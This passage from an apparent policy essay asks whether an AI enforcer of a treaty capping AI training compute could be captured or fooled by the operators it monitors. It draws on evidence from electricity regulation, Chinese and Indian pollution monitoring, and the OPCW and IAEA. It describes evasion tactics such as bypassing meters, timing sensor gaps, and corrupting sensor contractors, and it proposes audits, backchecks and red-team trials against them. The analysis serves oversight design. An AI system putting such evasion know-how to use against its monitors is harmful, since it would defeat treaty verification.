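However, they also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency, which could make its enforcement more lenient over time even if nobody changed their mind. Something similar could happen to an AI enforcer if operators complained loudly about strict versions and the treaty's members kept replacing those versions until a lenient one remained.

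The study examined attitudes and careers, so it provides little evidence about information. Fremeth and Holburn (2010) address information more directly in *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs*, which studies the state commissions that set electricity rates in the United States. A utility that wants to charge more can ask for a review, in which it presents evidence of its costs. A commission that thinks a utility is earning too much can start a review itself, but it must then find the evidence. In either case, the commission has to justify its decision with documented facts or risk losing in court. Fremeth and Holburn therefore expected poorly informed commissions to approve more rate increases and order fewer rate cuts, because they would find it expensive to build a case against the utility.

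The data covered 190 utilities in 48 states from 1980 to 2000, with 947 rate rises and 218 cuts. In a typical year, a utility had about a 24% chance of a rise and a 5% chance of a cut. The model estimated how these chances changed with the commission's likely sources of information, controlling for factors such as interest rates, fuel costs, new investment and lasting differences between states and utilities.

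| Change in the commission's situation | Chance of a rate rise | Chance of a rate cut |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners with 2.8 more years in office on average | 2.3 points lower | 1.9 points higher |
| More staff per resident* | No clear effect | 1.2 points higher |
| Larger recent rises for the utility's affiliates in other states* | 3.1 points higher | No clear effect |
| Larger recent cuts for those affiliates* | No clear effect | 1.2 points higher |
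| Recent penalty from the federal nuclear regulator | 5.1 points lower | No clear effect |
| State-funded advocate for consumers | 10.2 points lower | No clear effect |

*An increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies.

Commissions that probably knew more were harder on the utilities, which is roughly the opposite of what Olney predicted for the railroads. However, Bernstein's account was about ageing agencies, and a new commissioner can join a very old agency.

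Fremeth and Holburn found that commissioners' experience led to fewer extra cuts where large industrial customers, who lobby hard for low rates, were strongest. If long-serving commissioners had made the extra cuts because consumers had captured them, experience should have made the most difference there. It may have made less because those customers were already supplying the information that an experienced commissioner would have had.

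The evidence is still indirect, because Fremeth and Holburn could not observe what commissioners knew and used time in office as a rough substitute. Commissioners who please voters may also last longer in office. The effect of experience on rate rises passes the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test, though the effect on cuts is statistically stronger. Lower rates also aren't always in the public interest, because a utility needs revenue to maintain its network.

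### Poor information and changed loyalties

Poor information can make a regulator lenient without changing its goals. In the electricity data, when interest rates had risen by 2.4 percentage points since a utility's last review, its chance of a rate rise went up by 4.8 points. When they had fallen by the same amount, its chance of a cut went up by only 3.7 points. The difference may not be favouritism. Fremeth and Holburn point out that commissions have fixed budgets and may not be able to afford more reviews. They also describe a case in North Carolina, where a whistleblower alleged that Duke Energy had understated its regulated income by $124 million between 1998 and 2000. The state commission noticed nothing for almost three years, until the whistleblower alerted it, but a commission with no bias towards Duke could have missed this too.

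Giving a regulator better information is one way to tell whether it was ignorant or had changed loyalties. A regulator that only lacked information should become stricter when shown that a utility is overcharging. If it has come to share the utility's view of what counts as overcharging, the same facts will make little difference. The experienced commissions behaved more like regulators that had only lacked information. Soft capture is harder to classify because the regulator could get better information but chooses not to.

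So the electricity study supports the claim that regulators suffer from knowing less than firms do, but it gives little support to the further claim that this makes them favor the industry. A 2006 survey by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which Fremeth and Holburn quote, found "virtually no evidence" on whether unequal information fosters capture.

### Why missing evidence is hard to interpret

Those who expect capture through information can reply that they never expected much evidence of it. A bribe requires an agreement, which may leave payments, messages and witnesses. A company can send an accurate but selective report without any agreement, and the official who accepts it may sincerely believe it. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that influence on how regulators think is hard to prove, and that their demanding standard may miss real cases. They keep the standard because they think false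 alarms are now the more common mistake.

The reply is fair, but it makes the theory difficult to test. Suppose that capture through information leaves a trace only 5% of the time, and that an agency that hasn't been captured never shows one. Someone who put the chance of capture at 50% and then found no trace should lower the estimate only to about 49%. Finding nothing is therefore very weak evidence against capture, and it can't support the theory either.

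In the complex fields that McCarty describes, an agency's decisions may seem to favour the industry even if the regulator cares only about the public, so the decisions alone don't show whether the agency has been captured. Moss and Carpenter call this "observational equivalence", meaning that different theories predict the same visible behaviour. To tell the theories apart, somebody has to compare the regulator's findings with a measurement that the firm did not control, as researchers did when the Indian state of Gujarat reformed its pollution audits.

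### Which exchanges would be safe

If this view is right, cutting an AI enforcer off from the monitored parties would make it less accurate. Suppose the electricity company's meters show unusual power use at 100 data centres, 10 of which are doing banned runs, and the enforcer can carry out 40 inspections. If it ignores the operators and picks 40 sites at random, it will find about 4 of the 10. Suppose it instead considers the operators' explanations, and these lead it to correctly clear 80 honest sites and wrongly clear 2 guilty ones. It can then inspect all 18 remaining sites, find 8 banned runs, and use the other 22 inspections to check explanations it accepted.

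The advantage disappears if the guilty operators learn which explanation works. If all 10 used it, the enforcer would waste 10 visits on honest sites and find only about 3 banned runs with the other 30. Listening to operators is therefore useful as long as the enforcer keeps checking a random sample of the explanations it has accepted, and stops trusting an explanation once the checks show that operators are abusing it.

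An enforcer can most safely accept factual claims that somebody else can check. It could also copy the FAA and waive penalties for operators that report their own minor errors, such as a miscounted batch of chips. The waiver should not cover a run above the cap, or a report that arrives after the operator has learned of an inspection. The enforcer also should not use unchecked reports as its baseline or training data.

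Arguments about what the treaty means are riskier, because one successful argument can change every later decision. Operators could make these arguments openly to the treaty's members, so that rivals and critics could respond. What an enforcer tells operators also needs limits. In its worst exchange with Southwest, the FAA told the airline when inspectors would come. An AI enforcer has no good reason to warn an operator of a surprise visit.

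### A record that outsiders could test

An AI enforcer could leave a much better record than a human agency does, and the members could design that record around Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof.

Before enforcement begins, the members should record the purpose of the cap and how they would decide a set of sample cases, including awkward ones such as further training of a finished model. They should date and explain any later changes, so that an outsider can tell a new policy from drift that nobody approved.

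The record of each decision would include the evidence, who produced each part of it, which parts the enforcer checked and how, the verdict, and the version of the enforcer that reached it. It would also list the checks the enforcer considered but did not make. Every new version would judge the original sample cases again. If the first version had found breaches in 120 of the 200 cases and the current one found 60, with no change in the members' instructions, enforcement would have shifted.

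To show the cause, the record would have to include every submission and message from an operator, including those to the people who train, fund or maintain the enforcer. An outsider could then rerun the decision with one thing removed, which is impossible with human officials. Suppose the developers retrained the current version without the operators' arguments that further training counts as maintenance, and it went back to finding 115 breaches. That would be strong evidence that the arguments had caused most of the shift, and more reliable than the enforcer's stated reasons, which might not be the real ones.

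To protect the operators' secrets, the members could let a few auditors see the full record in confidence and publish only the results on the sample cases.

Intent would remain the hardest part to prove. The record could show that 30 operators made the same argument in the same month, but not whether they believed it or had agreed among themselves to weaken the cap. An investigator would need the companies' internal documents or a witness to establish that.

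## Whether automated measurement stops manipulation

An enforcer might not need to ask an operator how much computing it did. Instruments at the data centre could send readings of power and chip use straight to the enforcer. Optimists expect this to remove most of the operators' influence, while pessimists expect operators to manipulate the instruments instead of the reports.

China has tried something similar with air pollution nationwide, and economists have studied each step. The monitored parties were city governments. The central government set air quality targets and considered them when promoting city leaders, who also wanted to keep their factories running. Until 2012, the cities' own environmental bureaus collected the pollution figures and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them.

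### The day the readings went live

Between 2012 and 2014, the government connected the monitoring stations to a national network. The instruments for PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, stayed the same. But each reading now went to the central government in real time, so a bureau could no longer omit high readings or replace them with lower ones. If a station's readings differed from those of nearby stations, the system raised an alert.

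Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities that had published figures both before and after automation. They used a regression discontinuity design, which assumes that the air was much the same on the day before automation as on the day after. They fitted one line to the readings from the months before and another to the readings from the months after, giving most weight to the days closest to the change, and measured the gap between the lines on the date of automation. If a city's first line reached 65 on that date and its second line started at 100, the gap of 35 would be an estimate of how much the city had been hiding. Slow changes, such as the approach of winter, affect the slopes of the lines but do not create a gap between them.

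The average gap was 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of how much airborne particles dimmed sunlight showed no jump on the day of automation, and neither did instruments at US consulates in five Chinese cities, so dirtier air is unlikely to explain the gap. Some cities automated before their deadline and might have chosen a clean season to hide the change, but the gap was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that automated exactly on the deadline.

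Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the gap separately for 74 cities and found clear under-reporting in 33. In 12 cities the gap exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more. Officials also seem to have concentrated on PM10, the reading that mattered for their careers, which determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. The gap for nitrogen dioxide was much smaller, at 6%, and there was no clear gap for sulphur dioxide.

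Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced these results and found that they held up with different weather data and more flexible statistical models. The satellite measurements also showed a small jump in one part of the sample, but the replicators judged it too small to matter, and it did not appear in the full sample.

If an operator understated its computing by as much as these cities understated their pollution, it could pass off a run of 1.54 × 10^24 operations as one of 10^24, the treaty's cap. Automating the monitors ended cheating on that scale. However, the method detects only practices that ended on the day of automation. If a city sprayed water around its monitors both before and after that day, its readings were too low in both periods, and the gap between them does not include that understatement.

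### Cleaning the air around the monitor

Cities that could no longer easily falsify the readings could still change the air around the instruments. The government judged each city by the average of its stations' readings, so the cheapest way to improve the score was to clean up the few square kilometres around each station.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, looked for this using satellite estimates of PM2.5, the finest and most harmful particles, across China. After automation, pollution near the monitors fell by 3.2% compared with places farther away, although pollution in both areas had followed similar trends before. Pollution across whole cities also fell, but the drop was too small to distinguish from zero.

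The cities did little to hide what they were doing. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that 121 official documents from 72 cities mentioned measures specifically near monitors, such as limits on coal and traffic. Satellite heat data showed that industrial activity within 3 kilometres of a monitor became about 10% less likely, relative to unmonitored areas. The air near monitors also became more humid, which is consistent with spraying water to settle dust.

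The difference in air quality between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before automation. This is good evidence that some of the influence shifted from the reports to the areas around the monitors. But this did less harm than falsifying numbers. Monitors tend to be in built-up areas, so the people living near them did get cleaner air, even if the readings made the rest of the city look better than it was.

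Automation may also have reduced city-wide pollution by more than Yang and colleagues could detect. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, found that real-time monitoring led local officials to penalise more polluters and choose their targets better, and that it reduced pollution overall. They estimated that PM2.5 fell by less than one microgram per cubic metre, small enough that one study could easily find the effect and another miss it.

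A monitored party can also exploit the times when an instrument is off or unreliable. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US air monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor can typically miss up to 25% of its required data each quarter, and federal regulators ignore the missing days. *Pollution in the Rain* (Zhao and Yuan, 2026) describes Chinese firms that release untreated wastewater during heavy rain. The rain dilutes the wastewater, and water quality rules mainly assume dry weather.

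### The companies that ran the stations

Automated stations still need people to clean and repair them, and at first those people worked for the cities. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers to lower the readings. They took it out when the readings became suspiciously low and put it back when pollution rose.

In 2016 the environment ministry therefore transferred nearly 1,500 stations to six private companies. To prevent capture, the ministry chose the companies by tender and paid all their operating costs. Each company got cities in several provinces, which made it harder to form close ties with any one set of officials, and none ran stations in its home city. But the ministry did not stop companies from selling other services to the cities whose air they were measuring.

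Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform, cities favored the companies running their monitoring stations when awarding contracts. Among pairs of cities and companies that did any business between 2015 and 2018, the chance of a contract in a given quarter was 12.5% before the reform. Afterward, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points for the company running a city's stations, relative to the other five companies. Most of the contracts were for additional monitoring stations in industrial zones and less urban areas, so they were not obviously improper.

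After a city signed such a contract, its national stations reported between 3.3% and 5% less pollution, depending on the measure. Satellite estimates for the area around the stations did not change.

The case that cities and companies colluded to falsify readings rests on patterns that are hard to explain innocently, because nobody has produced an agreement between them. The most striking pattern is that contracts rose only in cities whose Communist Party secretary would be 57 or younger when the National People's Congress met in March 2018. By convention, officials at this level are unlikely to be promoted after the age of 57, and most promotions come around the Congress. If companies had won the contracts simply because they had got to know the cities better, the secretary's age should have made no difference.

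Rain normally lowers the readings by washing particles out of the air. After a city signed a contract with its monitor, rain lowered them by less, which is another sign that somebody may already have been spraying water.

Enforcement also changed. After a contract, a factory 30 to 45 kilometres from a station became 1.8 percentage points more likely to receive an air-pollution penalty in a given quarter, from a typical rate of about 3%. For factories within 15 kilometres, which tend to be larger and dirtier, the likelihood fell slightly if anything. Penalties for water and noise pollution did not shift in this way. Cities apparently had less reason to confront their biggest polluters once the readings looked good.

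Fisman and colleagues also considered whether the companies extorted the cities by keeping readings high until they got a contract. But readings did not rise before the contracts, and a city could have reported such a company to the ministry. The study's weakest point is probably the satellite data, which are much less precise than the station readings and might miss a real fall in pollution of a few per cent. The cities also chose when to sign, so the timing of the contracts was not random.

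The damage is hard to measure. Among the more polluted cities, those that signed contracts with their monitors saw a smaller real improvement in PM2.5. The shortfall was 65% to 130% of the benefit that Axbard and Deng attribute to real-time monitoring, but this is a rough comparison between two studies. In a 2025 version of the paper, Fisman and colleagues estimated that only about 13% of cities had signed such contracts, and that the contracts explained 19% of a recent national fall in reported PM2.5. They could not tell whether the 2016 reform had reduced pollution overall.

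Automation seems to have removed much more distortion than the contracts brought back. The figures cover different cities and partly different pollutants, but a gap of 35% across all the cities studied is far larger than a fall of up to 5% in a minority of them. A 5% distortion would let an operator report a run of 1.05 × 10^24 operations as one of 10^24, which treaty members might tolerate.

This could have happened even if the ministry was honest. An AI system with no career and no interest in contracts would have received the same false readings, though it might have compared them with other evidence sooner. Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate PM10 from satellite and weather data, and it explained 81% of the variation in readings taken after automation. An enforcer could use a similar model to flag stations that reported less pollution than the model predicted.

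Such a model would need evidence free of the cities' influence. Fisman and colleagues chose not to use a more detailed set of satellite estimates because its makers had combined the satellite data with readings from the ground stations. An AI enforcer could similarly combine all its sources to get the most accurate estimate, then mistakenly treat that estimate as an independent check on the stations.

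### Auditors that plants could not choose

The Chinese reforms were not experiments, and other things changed at the same time. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, for which an auditor visits three times and measures their pollution. Each plant chose its own auditor and usually paid about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors had presumably not taken all the measurements they reported.

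The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges also tested a random 20% of the auditors' readings with backchecks, visiting unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to measure the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers tied the auditors' pay to how well their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

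Near the end, the colleges also backchecked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from their boiler chimneys, but 59% of the backcheck readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just under the limit, where a plant would look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

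Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors.

The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because plants with smaller violations had less to fear from an honest audit. When the state pollution board's own inspectors found readings up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in less than 10% of cases. For readings above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

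Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package and could not say how much each part contributed. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, offer some clues. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. After a recent backcheck, auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might check those plants too.

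The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the backcheckers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The Chinese contracts are a good reason to take this warning seriously. The companies in China were also paid centrally and assigned to cities by an outside body, but the cities found another way to reward them, and the rise in contracts began soon after the reform.

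### What each reform changed

| | China, automation (2012–14) | China, private operators (2016) | Gujarat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the instrument | The city, as before | Six companies | An auditor picked at random |
| Who pays the holder | The city, as before | The ministry | A central pool |
| Who picks the place and time | Fixed stations that report every hour | The same stations | The plant knows when the auditor will come, but not when a backcheck will |
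| Who checks | The central government compares nearby stations | The central government, as before | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings |
| What still went wrong | Blocked samplers and clean-ups near stations | The city gave the companies other work | About 5% of readings falsely showed compliance |

Automation made it much harder to alter a reading after the instrument took it, but left the instrument under the city's control. The 2016 reform changed who held the instrument and who paid for it, but did not limit the holder's other income. Of the three reforms, only Gujarat's had somebody return to the same place and measure again, and it also has the best evidence of honest reporting afterwards.

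### A data centre's meter and logs

An operator could distort what is measured without altering any records, as the officials in Xi'an did with cotton. Chips that sign their own records would make the logs hard to alter, but they would not prevent this. Suppose an operator carries out a run of 1.5 × 10^24 operations on 1,000 chips. It powers half of them from a gas generator that bypasses the electricity meter and leaves the same half off its list of chips. The meter and the signed logs are both accurate, and they agree with each other. An enforcer using either one would calculate about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, which is below the cap.

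Using two instruments therefore helps only if the operator cannot hide the same chips from both. A third instrument could measure the heat leaving the building, since the hidden chips give off as much heat as the others. But the operator might claim that the extra heat came from other machinery, and somebody would have to inspect the building to check.

Whoever maintains the sensors also needs to be independent of the operator. An electricity company that supplies meter readings may not be neutral, because a large data centre could be its best customer or the host state could own it. The treaty's members could hire their own contractors, assign them to sites at random, and forbid them to do other business with operators or host governments during the contract and for some years afterwards. Fisman and colleagues suggest that a ban of this kind might have discouraged companies from bidding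 in China. The problem could be worse for AI, because so few people have the necessary skills. AI developers that choose and pay their own verifiers are in much the same position as Gujarat's plants under the old system.

The location of the sensors matters even more for computing than for pollution, because a city that cleans up around its monitors at least reduces some pollution, while moving a banned run from a monitored data centre to an unmonitored warehouse doesn't reduce the banned computing at all. To find such a run, the members would have to check some undeclared sites, for example by inspecting a random sample of large electricity users.

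Gaps in the data would be just as dangerous. Suppose the treaty let sensors miss 25% of each quarter, as the American rules typically do for air monitors. The operator would have about 23 unmonitored days every quarter, enough for 1,000 chips to perform nearly 8 × 10^23 operations. If it put the gaps at the end of one quarter and the start of the next, it would have 45 unmonitored days in a row, and a run needs only 29 to reach the cap. The enforcer could close this loophole by assuming that the chips ran at full power whenever a sensor was off. That would be hard on an operator whose sensor really had failed, but it would give operators a strong reason to keep the sensors working.

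Backchecks would probably work less well against a banned run than against a polluting plant. If an inspector with a portable meter had a 20% chance of visiting each month, an operator that cheated for ten months would have an 89% chance of at least one visit, while one that needed only a month would have a 20% chance. To deter a single run, the members would need more frequent checks, much larger penalties, or evidence that outlasts the run, such as generator wear or fuel delivery records.

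In the Chinese studies, researchers could detect manipulation because satellites had measured the same air without the cities' help. Satellites can miss a data centre of this size, so the members might have to rely on backchecks for nearly all their independent evidence.

### Trials with false feeds

Members could test how easily false feeds would fool an AI enforcer by creating some. They could adapt the experiment suggested earlier for comparing AI with officials, which relied on the electricity company's readings. This time, the teams playing the operators would try to corrupt every source they could reach, including those readings. They might edit the logs, bypass the meter, move the computing to another building, or offer the sensor contractor well-paid work on something else. A separate group would then recheck every site, including those where the enforcer had found nothing wrong,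 and record what the enforcer had missed.

The trial could also separate the reforms that Duflo and colleagues had to test together. Operators would maintain the sensors at some sites, and contractors assigned and paid by the members would maintain them at others. A third group of sites would use the same kind of contractors but add random backchecks, with results visible to the enforcer, and a bonus for accuracy. Detecting differences as large as Gujarat's would take a fairly small sample. About 35 tampering attempts under each arrangement, each at a separate site, would usually be enough to distinguish a 29% rate of undetected tampering from a 5% rate. Distinguishing 5% from 2% would take nearly 600 per arrangement.

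Some deliberate tampering should continue once the enforcer is in service. Duflo and colleagues mention a proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the principal secretly changes what a monitor is supposed to observe and sees whether the monitor reports it. Treaty members could arrange for a few sensors to give false readings every month, without telling the enforcer or the contractors which ones. A steady rise in the number of unreported false readings would be an early warning of capture. Inspectors from rival states could take turns doing the backchecks, so an operator would have trouble winning over all of them.

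The optimists would have a strong case if the enforcer caught nearly all the false feeds and still did after the teams had several rounds to learn from their failures. If it caught the edited logs but regularly accepted accurate readings from bypassed meters, operators could still influence it by controlling what the meters measure. The members would then do better to spend their money on people with portable meters than on a more capable enforcer.

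## What an enforcer can do when information is withheld

An operator that cannot fool a sensor can still refuse to let anyone install it. If the enforcer badly needs access, the operator may be able to trade access for lenient treatment. That would change enforcement even if every sensor reading were accurate. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether an AI enforcer would make such a deal.

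Two international agencies have years of experience with states that withheld information. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has been trying since 2013 to establish what weapons Syria had, and the IAEA, its nuclear counterpart, has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. People run both agencies and member states make the biggest decisions, so the cases are only analogies for an AI enforcer.

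### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in September 2013, soon after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It had to declare its whole chemical weapons programme, and it listed 26 locations. The OPCW confirmed the destruction of every declared production facility and of all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014, but it could not confirm that the declaration was complete.

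Inspectors kept finding gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and Syria's repeated amendments did not remove them. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report from May, lists 26 issues raised by the agency since 2014. Seven are closed, and the other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared.

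In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and settle the open issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the member states suspended several of Syria's rights under the treaty, but it still did not provide the missing information.

Access improved only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities let inspectors in. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 further locations may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 it had visited more than 20 locations, including some on the original list. That month, its inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several undeclared sites. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets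 were of the type used at Ghouta.

The OPCW still depends on Syria, although the Syrian government now wants to help. Its January 2026 report describes Syrian teams scouting suspected sites before the inspectors arrived. The OPCW asked to interview 23 people, mostly former staff of the chemical weapons programme, and the government said 11 were available. Someone removed 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo, and Syria is investigating. In March 2026 the inspectors had to leave for several weeks because of the war in the region. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he doubted a fully accurate declaration would ever be possible.

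Assad's government mostly obstructed the OPCW. It also tried to deceive the agency, and probably succeeded at particular sites, since the munitions stayed hidden for years. But the OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration as a whole, and it regularly told its members this for more than a decade. A captured agency would more likely have closed the awkward issues and certified the declaration.

### Iran's uncounted uranium

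The IAEA's difficulty in Iran is different, because it had already counted most of the uranium it can no longer find. Its June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Weapons need uranium enriched to about 90%. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* cites an IAEA yardstick by which the stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

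Iran had been reducing access for years. In February 2021 it stopped applying an agreement that let inspectors visit undeclared places, and closed its centrifuge workshops to them. In June 2022 it removed all the cameras and other equipment the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime.

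On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, which lets the agency check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

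The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections at all declared sites. IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* reported that Iran then admitted inspectors to almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran. Iran did not admit them to the bombed sites. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

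The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. After a June memorandum to end the war, the IAEA expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but the fighting resumed. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes council action as unlikely, because Russia and China oppose the decision and can veto any measure. By mid-November the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

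Satellites have replaced little of what the inspectors used to learn. By late 2025 they had shown no sign of renewed enrichment, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, thought all the uranium enriched to 60% was still at the bombed sites, according to the Israeli research institute INSS (2025). In early 2026 the agency saw in satellite images that vehicles were regularly going to the entrance of a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, so the agency asked for a visit, and Iran refused.

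Iran has blocked the IAEA since June 2025 without capturing it. Iran may also be deceiving the agency, but the agency has not so far accepted a false account of the uranium, since Iran has not given it one.

### Iran's reasons for refusing

Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, set out Iran's official case to the agency's board in September (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He said that no country could open its nuclear sites during military operations and under threat of further attacks, and that the IAEA had itself stopped inspecting first, for the same reason. He cited two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover obligations that have become impossible to perform and fundamental changes of circumstances. He also said that in 25 years of inspections the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of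 material.

In late November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added a political condition, saying that the IAEA could not demand to inspect attacked sites while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Eslami called the suspension a wartime security measure that had nothing to do with secrecy.

The safety argument is strong for a bombed site while the war continues. It is weaker now that, according to the United States, Britain, France and Germany, Grossi has repeatedly said that no technical reason prevents a visit. It also does not explain why Iran has sent no written report on its uranium, since nobody would have to enter a tunnel to write one. The "one gram" argument is now much weaker too, because an agency that cannot see the uranium cannot report that some of it is missing.

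However, a government may have an innocent reason to withhold even a written report. In November 2025 the board asked that the agency's reports include the locations of Iran's enriched uranium. Those reports go to the member states, including the two that bombed the sites. A government with no plan to build a weapon might well hesitate to tell its attackers where the uranium is, because they could bomb it.

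An AI enforcer that reported only a verdict could remove some of this difficulty if Iran believed nobody could extract the locations from the enforcer, but someone would still have to weigh the uranium.

### Whether refusal bought leniency

There is some evidence that monitored parties can get lenient treatment by granting access. In September 2021, Western powers dropped a planned resolution against Iran after it agreed to prolong some monitoring and invited IAEA head Rafael Grossi to Tehran (Asharq Al-Awsat, *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*). The agency's investigation of Iran's secret nuclear work also paused from 2015 to 2018, while the nuclear deal was in force, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*).

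The pause has a more ordinary explanation, since the board had formally closed the file in December 2015 after a final assessment. But the board made that decision a few months after the deal, and its members may have wanted to protect the deal. It is also hard to tell whether an agency is being tactful or is afraid. In November 2026 the IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards inspections, which a critic could call soft. But Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* shows that in the same report the agency refused to make the finding that mattered, that Iran had diverted no uranium.

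The evidence against softening is stronger, because the board acted several times when it could expect Iran to retaliate. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* describes how, after a resolution in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%. The board still found Iran in breach the following June, passed the resolution that led to the loss of the Cairo agreement, and referred Iran to the Security Council. The agency's staff also seem to have reported what they found, including findings that helped Iran. In May 2025 they reported clear evidence of past violations but found no evidence of a current secret programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*.

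Seven years passed between the first doubts about Syria's declaration and the suspension of its rights. The delay could reflect a fear of losing access, but states vote on such measures and have their own political reasons to delay them. At first, Syria could recover its rights only after completing all the measures the council had demanded in 2020, but in November 2025 the members allowed the council to restore those rights in view of "any progress made". This rewarded access, but it was hardly capture, because the government that benefited was not the one that had hidden the weapons.

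When inspected parties received leniency in exchange for access, most clearly in 2021, the states on the board granted it, not the inspectors. Replacing the inspectors with an AI system would therefore not prevent such bargains unless the states also gave up the power to make them.

Iran accuses the agency of the opposite fault, doing the West's bidding. Najafi called its reporting "politically influenced" and pointed out that the sponsor of the September resolution had bombed the sites in question. If the accusation were true, the problem would be different from capture by a monitored party, but just as serious for an enforcer that had to treat states equally.

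### Inferring guilt from silence

When a state refuses to provide data, an enforcer has to judge how likely it is that the state is cheating. Suppose 5 of a treaty's 100 members cheat. If 80% of the cheats withhold data, and 20% of the honest states do too, perhaps to protect military secrets, then 4 cheats and 19 honest states withhold it. The probability that a withholding state is a cheat is therefore 4/23, or about 17%.

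A refusal raises the probability of a breach from 5% to 17%. Cooperation is evidence of compliance, since only one of the 77 states that hand over their data is cheating. But an enforcer that treated every refusal as proof of a breach would be wrong about 19 of the 23 states that refuse.

The answer depends heavily on how often honest states refuse:

| Honest states that withhold data | Chance that a withholding state is a cheat |
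|---|---|
| 2% | 68% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 80% | 5% |

If war or secrecy gives most honest states a good reason to refuse, a refusal is weak evidence of cheating. In the bottom row, honest states refuse exactly as often as cheats do, so the enforcer learns nothing from a refusal. A refusal makes cheating more likely than not only if fewer than about 4% of honest states refuse.

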